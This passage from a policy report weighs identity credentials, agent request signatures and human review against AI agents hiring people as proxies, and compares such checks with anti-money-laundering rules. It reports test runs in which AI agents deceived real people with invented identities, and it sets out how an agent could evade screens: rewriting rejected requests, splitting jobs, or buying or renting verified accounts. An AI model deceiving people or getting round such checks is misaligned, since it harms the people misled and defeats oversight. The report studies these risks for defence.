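Her phone also combines the secret with the platform's name to produce a pseudonym, which is the same every time she uses that platform. She therefore cannot open a second account there, or return under a new email address if the platform bans her. Her pseudonym is different on any other site, and even if the two sites and the issuer pooled their records, the credential would not help them link her pseudonyms. They might still recognise her by her internet address or browser settings, which the credential does not hide.

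Much of the infrastructure for this is nearly ready in Europe, where every EU member state must offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) shows how the wallets could support a simpler scheme without any new technical standard. A person would use the wallet to prove their identity to one issuer, receive a batch of blindly signed tokens, and spend one token each time they started a session on a website. The site could check the token without contacting the issuer or the government.

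The simpler scheme drops the pseudonym, so a platform could not recognise someone it had banned. Its token limit is also easy to get round for now, because the issuer counts tokens against a code name that the wallet generates, and today's wallets let people delete that name and get another. Porcelli's design is a proposal that nobody has yet tested on a large population.

#### Lent and rented credentials

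The best evidence on what people do with such credentials comes from Idena, a blockchain network that tried to give each person exactly one account. To keep an account, its owner had to solve six picture puzzles in two minutes every one to three weeks, at the same time as every other owner. Programs could not solve the puzzles at the time, and hardly anyone could do two sets at once. Idena also locked a fifth of each account's earnings. Buying an account was risky because the seller could still withdraw the locked money, which destroyed the account.

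*The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how "puppeteers" paid Idena participants to keep turning up for the puzzles and hand over control of their accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least about 40% of all accounts and collected almost half of the rewards. Nikulin co-founded Idena and had little reason to exaggerate its failure. Idena paid each account $2 to $14 per round, which gave puppeteers a reason to collect accounts. A credential that earned nothing by itself would tempt fewer people, unless a requester offered to pay for it.

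A requester trying to hide an AI system might well rent a person's credential. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire or periodically asking holders to prove themselves again. This helps against theft, but Idena's participants proved themselves every few weeks and still rented out their accounts. A ban would be a stronger deterrent, because a person who lent out their only credential could lose access to the platform permanently, but the platform would first have to catch the misuse. Porcelli accepts that a site cannot tell a rented token from one that its owner has lent to a program for an honest purpose. A rented token also cannot be traced to its owner, because the anonymity that protects dissidents extends to people who rent out their credentials.

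Like other identity checks, a personhood credential could help against AI proxies only if platforms asked requesters for one.

#### The power of issuers

Any issuer can refuse someone a credential, and Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government might deny credentials to dissidents. In Porcelli's scheme, someone whose government revoked their digital identity could not get new tokens, but the tokens they already held would work until they expired. A government that ran the issuer would know who had collected tokens and how often, but not which sites they visited.

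Adler and colleagues want several issuers to compete, so that someone refused by one can try another. But this weakens the limit on accounts per person. If a platform accepts credentials from five issuers, one person can open five accounts, and a careless or corrupt issuer can let in any number of fake people. Most issuers would probably also rely on a government document, which wouldn't help the 800 million people without one. An issuer could use iris scans instead, as the company World does. World says it has verified about 18 million people, but it has to collect biometric data from everyone it enrols.

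### Identifying the operator behind an agent

Another approach asks AI agents, rather than people, to identify themselves. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard, describes how agents can do this by signing their requests. The company running an agent creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address. When the agent contacts a gig platform, its software uses the private key to sign the request, along with the platform's address and an expiry time. The platform fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches.

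A match proves only that the request came from someone who holds the private key. As Meunier and Major point out, it does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can also start again at a new web address.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has set up a working group on the subject. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, the group planned to submit its main standards for approval in April 2026. Porcelli reports that it had adopted a first draft by the end of October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity already publish signing keys, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, an unofficial guide.

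"Know your agent" schemes try to check things that a signature does not. One from Skyfire also verifies identity, according to Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic*. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, uses the name for a broader set of checks. A service would check who runs the agent, whether its user's permission covers the exact action, and whether the action is within the service's own limits before doing anything important.

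Suppose a company's agent for answering customers' emails tries to hire someone on a gig platform to rent a server. The platform would see the operator's signature and a permission that covers emails but not hiring. It could refuse the job and alert the company without asking any worker for a document. This works only if the company wrote the permission narrowly, because a permission to "do whatever the business needs" would let the job through.

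There is almost no evidence yet of how well such schemes work. Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that the parts can fit together, but does not know whether the approach will transfer to services such as housing or health.

The larger problem is that agents don't have to sign. Meunier and Major leave the choice to whoever runs the agent, and their protocol is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. The IETF working group has expressly excluded techniques for distinguishing people from bots that do not take part. An agent working through its user's own browser sends the same cookies and device signals as the user would, so its requests may look like an ordinary customer's. The platform could demand a personhood credential from every requester who did not sign, but then ordinary people would face a check again, and the agent could pay one of them for a credential.

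So Loosemore also recommends controls that work whether or not an agent declares itself, such as spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the account holder and a way to undo an action. If an agent had started hiring through its user's account, sending "Did you mean to post this job?" to the user's phone might stop it. The message would not help if the agent had opened its own account and also controlled the phone number.

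Identifying operators also takes privacy from people who have good reasons to run a program anonymously. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let websites admit bots and limit their requests without tying a request to a particular sender. It could slow down an agent that posted hundreds of jobs, but investigators couldn't trace the agent's operator.

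### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

Any of these checks will sometimes stop the wrong person, so it matters how quickly that person can correct the mistake. Loosemore wants services to give a reason whenever they refuse an agent, and to send the agent's user a receipt for anything the agent does. A reason is only useful if it is specific. Uber told Pa Edrissa Manjang about "continued mismatches", which gave him nothing he could disprove. If it had listed the dates and places of the suspicious logins, he might have been able to show where he was.

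Human review may cost less than platforms fear. Suppose a platform with a million jobs wrongly flags 0.4% of them, or 4,000, and an employee paid $20 an hour spends 15 minutes on each. The reviews cost $20,000, or two cents per job on the platform. If the rules wrongly flag 6% of jobs, the cost rises to 30 cents per job, which gives the platform a reason to write better rules. Reviewers also need the right records, which the staff who handled Manjang's complaint did not have.

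The EU's two-week deadline for answering gig workers is much shorter than Manjang's wait, but two weeks without pay is a long time for someone with no savings. A platform could apply the idea behind tiered accounts by letting a suspended worker keep taking a few low-risk jobs until it decides the appeal. That would be hard to justify for a worker suspected of violence, but much easier for one suspended because a selfie was too dark.

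Companies that keep identity documents for appeals risk leaking them. One compromise is to immediately delete the documents of people who pass, and keep those of people who fail until the appeal deadline. Personhood credentials involve a similar trade-off. Adler and colleagues want issuers to store as little as possible, but an issuer that stores almost nothing may struggle to replace a credential when someone loses their phone.

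A rule can also have an expiry date, which forces the authorities to decide whether to keep it. American law limits orders like the one on cash transactions near the Mexican border to 180 days unless the Treasury renews them. That deadline and the lawsuits may have prompted FinCEN to raise its $200 threshold. But FinCEN renewed the order without having to show that it had caught anyone. An expiry date is a much stronger safeguard if the law requires evidence of results before renewal.

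## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Banks, gig platforms, cloud providers and AI companies check people for different reasons, but the checks tend to hurt the same kinds of people and have similar weaknesses.

| Case | Who faces the check | Who loses the service | Who bears the cost | Reasons and appeal | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Banking for remittance firms and charities** | The firm or charity, and indirectly its customers | Small firms; some charities, especially peacebuilding groups | Migrants, their relatives and aid recipients | General reasons at best; Dahabshiil had to sue | Cash couriers, personal accounts, other firms' accounts |
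| **Personal and business bank accounts** | Every customer | People with unusual payments or without standard documents | The customer, who may wait weeks for their money | Often no reasons; an ombudsman in Britain | Deposits just under the reporting limit, bought accounts |
| **Gig work** | The worker, rarely the requester | Workers who fail a selfie check; migrants without papers | The worker, in lost pay | Often vague; written reasons and a review under the EU directive | Rented accounts |
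| **Cloud computing (US proposal)** | Foreign customers, and Americans who must show they are American | People who need anonymity or cannot prove who they are | Customers and small providers | Each provider would set its own procedure | Stolen documents, shell companies, a helper with genuine papers |
| **AI models** | Some users of OpenAI and Anthropic | Users with unsupported documents or locations; for over two weeks in 2026, everyone using Fable 5 | The user | Appeal forms at Anthropic; at OpenAI only if the notice offers an appeal | Bought accounts, models run at home |

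### Refusals, costs and rented identities

Banks dropped remittance firms whose fees did not cover the cost of checking them and the risk of a fine. Anthropic switched off two models for everyone when it could not tell which users the government had barred. In both cases, much of the harm fell on honest customers. Thomson Reuters describes financial institutions as similarly cautious about reporting, in that they tend to file a report rather than risk missing something.

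Heavy penalties are only one reason firms refuse too many people. Amazon's platform suspended honest workers even though it faced no comparable fines. American regulators are nonetheless trying to reduce the penalties for small mistakes. A rule that the Federal Reserve proposed in July 2026 would direct enforcement at "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). This could help a customer who is profitable but hard to assess, but it would do less for a courier whom the platform can replace in minutes.

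The people with the fewest documents are often the least profitable customers, so several checks can exclude the same person. Suppose a bank, a phone company, a gig platform and a cloud provider each wrongly refuse 2% of honest applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 8% of people will be refused at least once, and most of them will still have the other three services. If all four refuse people for lack of the same document, the same 2% will be refused by all four. A regulator who looked at each check separately would find a 2% error rate in both situations.

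Determined evaders use someone else's identity. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research that found merchants selling ready-made Twitter accounts had registered 10% to 20% of all the accounts the site later flagged as spam. The merchants earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in ten months. Mehta and Deshkumar also describe how a requester could hire one worker to create verified accounts and another to pose as their owner, without either worker knowing about the other.

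### What money-laundering rules catch and cost

Evidence of how much such checks catch is surprisingly poor even for money laundering, where it should be best because the rules have been in force for decades. Halliday, Levi and Reuter, in *Why Do Transnational Legal Orders Persist?* (2021), find that the rules impose extensive costs and harm the public, while nobody has measured their benefits with any precision.

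*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) argues that anti-money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the worldwide figures behind this. The authorities intercept about $3 billion of the estimated $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties.

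Pol concedes that the data are poor and the findings cannot be definitive, but the error would have to be very large to reverse them. If criminals made only $1 trillion, the authorities would still have intercepted only 0.3% of it. If compliance cost a tenth of Pol's figure, it would still cost ten times what the authorities recovered.

European estimates are higher but still low. Between 2010 and 2014, EU countries froze 2.2% of the estimated proceeds of crime and finally confiscated 1.1%, according to Europol figures in Statewatch's *Crime pays well, says Europol report* (2016). A later Europol report estimated the yearly takings of nine criminal markets at €92 billion to €188 billion. Seizures amounted to 2.2% to 4.4% of that, according to Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, which also quotes Europol's warning that even the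 larger estimate was too low. European ministers have since discussed a confiscation rate of less than 2%, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*.

Each of these percentages is a fairly well-recorded sum divided by a guess. Europol's *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* borrows the phrase "mythical numbers" to describe many estimates of what organised crime earns. The seizures also include money that police found through ordinary detective work, so they don't measure what the banks' checks achieved.

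#### From reports to investigations

In the United States, FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports, the routine filings on cash transactions above $10,000. That year, 11.7% of the criminal investigations opened by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, began with a report of some kind.

In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026) estimates that financial reports started about 275 IRS investigations. He assumes that the IRS opened about 2,631 in total, the average for previous years, and sets his estimate against compliance costs of an estimated $59 billion a year. The 275 covers only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report, and including those that began with other kinds of report brings the figure to about 308. The comparison with 28.7 million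 reports is also harsh, because most of those are routine cash reports. The IRS opened about one investigation from a suspicious activity report for every 17,500 such reports. These figures cover only the IRS, while FinCEN says that 464 agencies can search the database.

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed banks for its study *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017, the participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of these reports. This rate would not include reports that investigators used without contacting the bank. If it applied to all the reports, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The banks employed more than 14,000 people on this and related work, at a cost of about $2.4 billion.

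Investigators use cash reports even less. They used FinCEN's main search system to look at about 5.4% of those filed between 2014 and 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. The GAO calculates that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% every year since 2014. The IRS points out that the main subject in nearly half of its investigations had a cash report for less than $20,000, but those reports did not necessarily help to catch the suspects.

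#### Deterrence and later use

The amount of money seized is an incomplete measure of success, because rules that kept criminals from using banks entirely would leave no criminal money there to seize. Ferwerda (2018) asked European officials what the rules were for and heard many answers, including fighting drug crime, confiscating assets and simply complying with the FATF's recommendations.

Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a blog post, argues that anti-money-laundering checks deter crime by making money more expensive to move, which acts as a tax on crime even when the police seize nothing. It draws on records that Dutch police seized from six operations that moved drug money to Colombia between 2003 and 2011. Couriers typically carried €300,000 in an altered suitcase. The operators paid 3% to change small notes into €500 notes and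 2% to 3% to the courier. Flights, lost shipments and profit brought the full cost to 10% to 15%, against about 0.5% for a bank transfer. At 12%, moving one suitcase cost €36,000 instead of €1,500.

This is good evidence that some traffickers avoided banks at considerable expense. It does not show how many did, since the records cover only six operations that the police caught. The study also called its explanation for the traffickers' choice highly speculative. One reader of the post objected that much of the "tax" goes to other criminals. The tax still reduces the trafficker's profit, but it also pays for a smuggling industry.

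The other defence is that reports help investigations that began in some other way. In 88.6% of the IRS investigations opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had at least one report on file, and the IRS (2026) searched the reports in 94% of its cases. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some connection to reports that year, and courts convicted 2,795. These figures show that reports are widely available to investigators, but not how much the reports contributed to the investigations. About two-thirds of the IRS's main subjects had a cash report, but so would many honest restaurant owners. Anthony recounts that a former director of FinCEN asked the FBI what it used the data for and was told it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

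Anthony argues that investigators who already have a suspect could get the same information with a warrant. This is persuasive for ordinary bank records, provided the police know which bank to ask, and FinCEN already has a system for finding out. In fiscal 2025 it passed on 1,065 requests about 6,883 suspects to nearly 14,000 institutions, which found 64,259 matches. But a warrant could not obtain an employee's suspicion if nobody had written it down, and some cases start with suspicious activity reports. Judge and Kashyap (2024) accept that the rules help law enforcement but warn that they can limit civil liberties in ways that are not apparent. Agencies searched the reports 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, and customers do not normally learn about searches for them.

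### How often a flag would be right

Suppose that gig platforms handle 100 million tasks a year and that 100 of these come from AI systems acting without permission. If a screen catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.4% of the other tasks, it produces 90 correct flags and about 400,000 false alarms. Roughly one flag in 4,400 is correct.

The 0.4% is the false-alarm rate of Mehta and Deshkumar's rules, calculated from their own labels. The 90% is an assumption and is probably too high, because none of those rules tests for AI requesters. The table shows how the result changes with the number of real cases and the false-alarm rate.

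| Real cases in 100 million tasks | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 9 | 400,000 | 1 in 44,000 |
| 100 | 6% | 90 | 6,000,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 90 | 400,000 | 1 in 4,400 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 9,000 | 400,000 | 1 in 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 900,000 | 396,000 | 7 in 10 |

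When real cases are rare, the share of flags that are correct is approximately the base rate times the catch rate, divided by the false-alarm rate. With 100 cases, this is 0.000001 × 0.9 ÷ 0.004, or 0.000225. Catching all 100 cases instead of 90 would raise the share by only a ninth, while halving the false-alarm rate would double it. For half the flags to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag only about one legitimate task in a million.

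The last row shows why a similar screen could work well against fraud. Mehta and Deshkumar classified 17% of the RentAHuman jobs as abuse, so even fairly crude rules would find plenty of it. A platform that screened for both fraud and AI requesters might report a high success rate without catching any AI requesters.

A platform can also raise the base rate by starting from a complaint instead of examining everyone. FinCEN has a programme that tries to stop stolen money after victims report it. In fiscal 2025 people and businesses reported $362.6 million to the programme, and its partners froze $182.2 million, about half. That share is much higher than the confiscation rates for crime in general, though the programme's cases may be easier than most. The equivalent for AI proxies would be a quick way for workers to report a suspicious job, but it would miss errands that seemed innocent to the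 worker.

#### What a second review changes

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the platform does next. If it deletes the task and a worker loses $25, the 400,000 false alarms cost workers $10 million a year. If it instead suspends a different worker for a week each time, and each normally earns $500 a week, the false alarms cost workers $200 million a year.

A short human review before the platform acts would reduce this greatly. If a reviewer paid $20 an hour spends 15 minutes on each flag, the reviews cost $2 million. Suppose the reviewers clear 99% of the legitimate tasks and recognise 80% of the real cases. The platform then blocks about 4,000 legitimate tasks and 72 real ones, so one block in 57 is correct. Workers lose $100,000 from deleted tasks, or $2 million from suspensions. However, the reviewers let through 18 real cases that the software had caught.

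Human review works only if the reviewer can get information the software did not have. Reading "buy a backpack and leave it at this address" a second time will not reveal who wants the backpack. The reviewer might have to ask the requester for an explanation, or ask the account holder to confirm the job.

Reviews also have to stay cheap. Banks say they spend an average of 21.41 hours on each suspicious activity report, against an official estimate of 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The higher figure comes from the Bank Policy Institute, whose members have an interest in reducing reporting requirements. At $20 an hour, 400,000 reviews would cost about $16 million on the official estimate and $171 million on the banks'. If the law punished platforms only for the cases they missed, reviewers would have a strong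 incentive to spend longer on each flag and clear fewer of them, as banks do.

### Where the comparison with finance fails

Money laundering is common enough for investigators to study. In fiscal 2025, 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to bank reports, and the resulting convictions give banks some idea of what real laundering looks like. Nobody has a comparable collection of tasks that AI systems posted without permission. A platform could measure how many honest users its screen stopped, but it would have to guess how many AI requesters it caught. Banks' experience may therefore make such a screen look more promising than it is.

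An AI system can also change its requests more easily than a launderer can. Someone who wants to deposit $1 million in cash without triggering a report must make more than 100 deposits, and somebody has to carry the cash to the bank each time. An errand has no fixed amount to hide, and if a platform rejects an agent's job, the agent can rewrite it in seconds and try again. If a screen catches each version 90% of the time and the results are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 65% after ten attempts and 90% after 22. In practice the results would not be fully independent, and a platform could block an account after several rejections, so the agent might need more accounts. The agent could also split the job into parts, which would give the screen more chances to catch something but make each part look more innocent.

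A specific reason for a refusal helps an honest user correct a mistake, but an AI agent could use it to rewrite its submission so that it passes. A platform could give the details only to the person reviewing an appeal, but honest users would then know as little about why they were refused as bank customers often do.

The two defences of money-laundering rules are also weaker for AI proxies. A trafficker who loses 12% of each shipment may find the business less attractive, but the cost may stop an agent pursuing a goal only if the agent runs out of money. Having to buy a verified account for $150 would stop an agent with $40 to spend, but not one that controlled a company's credit card. Records would also be less useful to investigators, because a bank account often leads to someone who profited from the crime, whereas an errand may lead only to a worker who knew nothing about it.

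The largest difference may be how much harm a single missed case can do. The harm from laundering is spread over many transactions, so the share of criminal money that the authorities stop is a reasonable, if incomplete, measure of success. With AI proxies, most of the harm might come from one case in 100, such as an agent that obtained computers nobody could switch off. A screen that catches 90% of cases would have a 10% chance of missing that one if all cases were equally easy to catch. The chance is probably higher, because an agent capable of doing the most damage would also be among the best at writing a request that looks harmless.

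## Whether the costs are justified against an uncertain threat

Nobody can say how likely an AI system is to cause a disaster by using people, but a government can work out how likely the disaster would have to be to justify a particular check.

### The break-even test

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, used this method to judge American spending against terrorism. Let p be the yearly chance of the disaster without the check, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that the check removes, and C the yearly cost of the check. The check pays if

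p × L × r > C

which means that p must be greater than C ÷ (L × r).

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American governments raised their yearly spending on homeland security by about $75 billion. Mueller and Stewart assumed that the extra money removed 45% of the risk, which they thought generous. To break even, it would have had to stop 1,667 attacks a year that each did $100 million of damage, or about one a year that did $200 billion, the estimated loss from the 2001 attacks. Even against a nuclear bomb in the middle of New York, with a loss of $5 trillion, the spending would pay for itself only if such an attack would otherwise happen at least once every 30 years.

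Narrower spending was easier to justify. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) calculated that the FBI's $3 billion counter-terrorism budget would pay for itself if it removed 90% of the risk of an attack like September 11, assuming one would otherwise happen every 60 years.

They left privacy and time spent in airport queues out of C. This favoured the spending, but most of it still failed the test. The same omission would greatly understate the cost of an identity check, because most of that cost falls on the people being checked. Suppose a law made gig platforms check 50 million workers a year. At $10 each for software and staff, the platforms would pay $500 million. If each worker spent half an hour on the check, at $20 an hour, that would add another $500 million. If the check wrongly excluded 1% of them and each lost $2,000 in pay, that would add $1 billion.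 C would then be $2 billion, without counting privacy or stolen documents.

If the disaster would cost $1 trillion and the check removed 1% of the risk, p would have to exceed 20%, or about one such disaster every five years without the check. If the check removed 10% of the risk, p would have to exceed 2%, or about one every 50 years.

### When the possible loss is enormous

People who fear an AI system that nobody can switch off estimate that it would cause far more than $1 trillion in losses. This table shows how likely that disaster would have to be for a check costing $2 billion a year to break even.

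| Loss | Check removes 0.01% of the risk | Check removes 1% | Check removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2,000 disasters a year | 20 a year | 2 a year |
| $1 trillion | 20 a year | 20% a year | 2% a year |
| $100 trillion | 20% a year | 0.2% a year | 0.02% a year |
| $10,000 trillion | 0.2% a year | 0.002% a year | 0.0002% a year |

A loss of $100 trillion is roughly one year of world economic output. Someone might reach the figure in the last row by counting the lives of future generations. With a loss that large, a check that removes 1% of the risk is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is more than one in 50,000 a year, and nobody can show that it is lower.

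Almost any check would be justified on these terms, and so would many other measures. A government cannot afford them all, so it has to choose those that would remove the most risk for the money, and that depends on r. Mistakes about r also matter more when the possible loss is enormous, because a check that made the disaster even slightly more likely would do far more harm than good. A check could do this by, for example, taking security staff away from work that finds attackers, as one think tank feared the US cloud proposal would.

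For a check on AI proxies, r is the product of three rates: how often a disaster would need human help, how often the agent would look for that help on a service that makes the check, and how often the check would then stop it. If these are 20%, 25% and 20%, r is 1%. For r to reach 10%, they would have to be something like 50%, 50% and 40%. That is a lot to expect when an agent can move to a marketplace without checks or buy a verified account. It may not even need a marketplace. The agents that AISI caught targeting real people in July 2026 approached them directly and did not pay anyone.

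Mueller and Stewart argue persuasively that people who justify general security spending by pointing to nuclear terrorism should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism. Likewise, someone who fears an uncontrollable AI system should first consider closer monitoring by the companies that run powerful agents.

Cheap measures can also reduce risk more than expensive ones. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centres in which having people report suspicious packages reduced the risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrance, which was costly and inconvenient, reduced it by only 15%. A button that let gig workers report suspicious jobs might likewise reduce risk more than an identity check, though nobody seems to have compared them.

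### Bostrom and surveillance to prevent ruin

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most ambitious argument for watching everyone. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nobody could have kept the method secret for long or removed the materials from circulation. If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city, today's population would include about 8,000 such people. Civilisation could survive only if the police could notice and stop almost anyone who started building a bomb.

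Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make ruin extremely likely unless governments gain much stronger powers of policing or international control. He defines ruin as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

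To show what enough policing might involve, Bostrom describes a device that everyone wears around the neck. It films and records them continuously, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers review what the software flags. At about $140 per person, it would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as a reason for such powers but does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them, which include the danger that a despot could use the system to prevent any rebellion.

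Bostrom's argument gives little support to the checks proposed for gig platforms, because it requires surveillance that almost never fails. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be lost. An identity check that people can get round by buying an account for $150 would be nowhere near good enough. Someone who fully accepted Bostrom's reasoning would have to ask for something much more intrusive, or for protection at the few places where a disaster could start.

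*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay cross-posted to an effective altruism forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If the true figure were one in a billion rather than one in a million, the police would have to find eight people instead of 8,000. A defender of Bostrom could reply that AI systems change the numbers, because every copy of a model shares its faults, so thousands of agents might misbehave in the same way at once. The AISI incident offers slight support for this, since most of the runs that went wrong used the same model, though none of the agents was trying to cause a catastrophe. But if the fault lies in one model, its developer can correct or withdraw it, which is much easier than watching eight billion people.

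### Waldron and the people who bear the cost

The $2 billion total in the example is distributed very unequally. Of the 50 million workers, 49.5 million would lose half an hour each. The other 500,000, who had done nothing wrong, would each lose half an hour and $2,000.

*The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy* (Macdonald, 2009) cites two objections by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron to the idea that governments should balance liberty against security. First, anti-terrorism laws usually take liberty from a small part of the population, often members of ethnic minorities, while the talk of balance suggests that everyone gives up a little for their own safety. Second, balancing assumes that a greater danger automatically justifies a greater loss of liberty, but rights exist partly to protect people from that kind of calculation.

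Waldron, in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (2010), argues that there are things a community may not do to protect itself even if it believes they are necessary, such as torturing people or rounding up Muslim residents in camps. Asking a courier for a selfie is not comparable, so an absolute prohibition on such acts would not rule out identity checks. The objection that the burdens are unfairly distributed does apply to these checks, because couriers whose faces the software recognises less reliably, migrants without the usual papers and customers who send money to Somalia all bear more than their share.

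The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend trading some liberty for security. In their view, sensible governments have usually already increased security where they could do so without reducing liberty, so any further increase must reduce it. Refusing the trade, they argue, is also a choice, and it leaves future victims less safe. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, takes seriously the related objection that people need security before they can enjoy any rights.

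Macdonald replies that governments often miss ways to improve security that barely restrict liberty. In 2004 as many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States, and officials did not inspect 95% of them. Inspecting more would have cost money but restricted hardly anyone's liberty. Similar measures are possible against AI proxies. RentAHuman could show workers which jobs arrived through software, and companies could monitor their own agents more closely. Neither measure would require workers to provide documents.

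If a government decides that it needs the check anyway, it could at least spread the cost. A charge of $20 on each of the 50 million checks would raise $1 billion, enough to repay everyone in the example who was wrongly excluded. Repayment would work only if the platforms admitted their mistakes, and money that arrives months later is of limited use to a worker with rent due this month.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience

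Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can put a useful number on p. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that an insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. Nobody has comparable records or a precise model for AI catastrophes, so forecasters rely on personal judgement and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

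The break-even test partly avoids this problem because it solves for p, so the government doesn't have to know p in advance. But the government still has to supply L and r with little evidence for either, and then decide whether p is above the threshold. If the threshold is 2% and informed people's estimates of p range from 0.01% to 10%, the test clarifies what they disagree about but doesn't settle it.

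Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an AI system causes a catastrophe by acting against its users' or developers' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. It is not obvious how a cost-benefit calculation could assign a value to a breach of that principle.

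They would put the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source. An AI model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they would rely on spam filters and secure browsers rather than try to build a model that nobody can misuse. The same reasoning applies to errands run by AI proxies. A company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order without identifying whether it comes from a terrorist, an AI agent or a proxy who doesn't know what the order is for.

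The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but thinks they underestimate the danger, because AI systems develop abilities that even their makers did not expect. He concludes that governments may need extraordinary powers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reply that society has absorbed such shocks before. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and these tools became a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the adjustment was painful and that hospitals, schools and small government agencies are still poorly defended.

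Recent events have weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 assumption that organisations would give an AI system important work only after it had behaved well in less critical settings. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June 2026, about seven weeks before AISI discovered, in a test with unusual conditions, that the model would invent false identities to deceive real people. Resilience also works badly against a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some of the policies they favour, such as openly releasing powerful models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever existed.

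Their later essay offers a practical way to decide how much justification a measure needs. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of a harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A law requiring every gig worker to pass an identity check because of AI proxies would have the first two features. The order that led Anthropic to shut down two models in June arguably had all three, since a minister imposed it by letter in response to expected misuse, and it cut off users who had not misused the models.

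### Narrow checks before they are needed

People who disagree about surveillance often agree about narrow checks on dangerous supplies. Bostrom suggests stricter customer checks by companies that sell biotechnology equipment and materials, and background checks for staff in certain laboratories. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. For cloud computing, Lu favours narrow rules based on objective figures, such as how much computing power a customer used, that leave the customer's data alone.

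The main reason to introduce such checks early is that they might not be ready in time otherwise. Bostrom notes that a dangerous discovery might give the world only hours or days of warning, while a sophisticated monitoring system takes years to build. A government could therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, which is cheaper than running it. If a standby system cost $50 million a year and would remove 1% of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, it would be worth its cost if p were above 0.5%. The threshold for the $2 billion check is 20%.

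A standby system is less harmless than it seems. A later government could abuse it just by switching it on, and Bostrom calls the extreme version "turnkey totalitarianism." The system may also fail when it is first needed, because nobody has used it. A small check that operates every day, such as one on buyers of dangerous materials, is safer in both respects, because its staff learn from real cases and extending it to the whole population would take a visible new decision.

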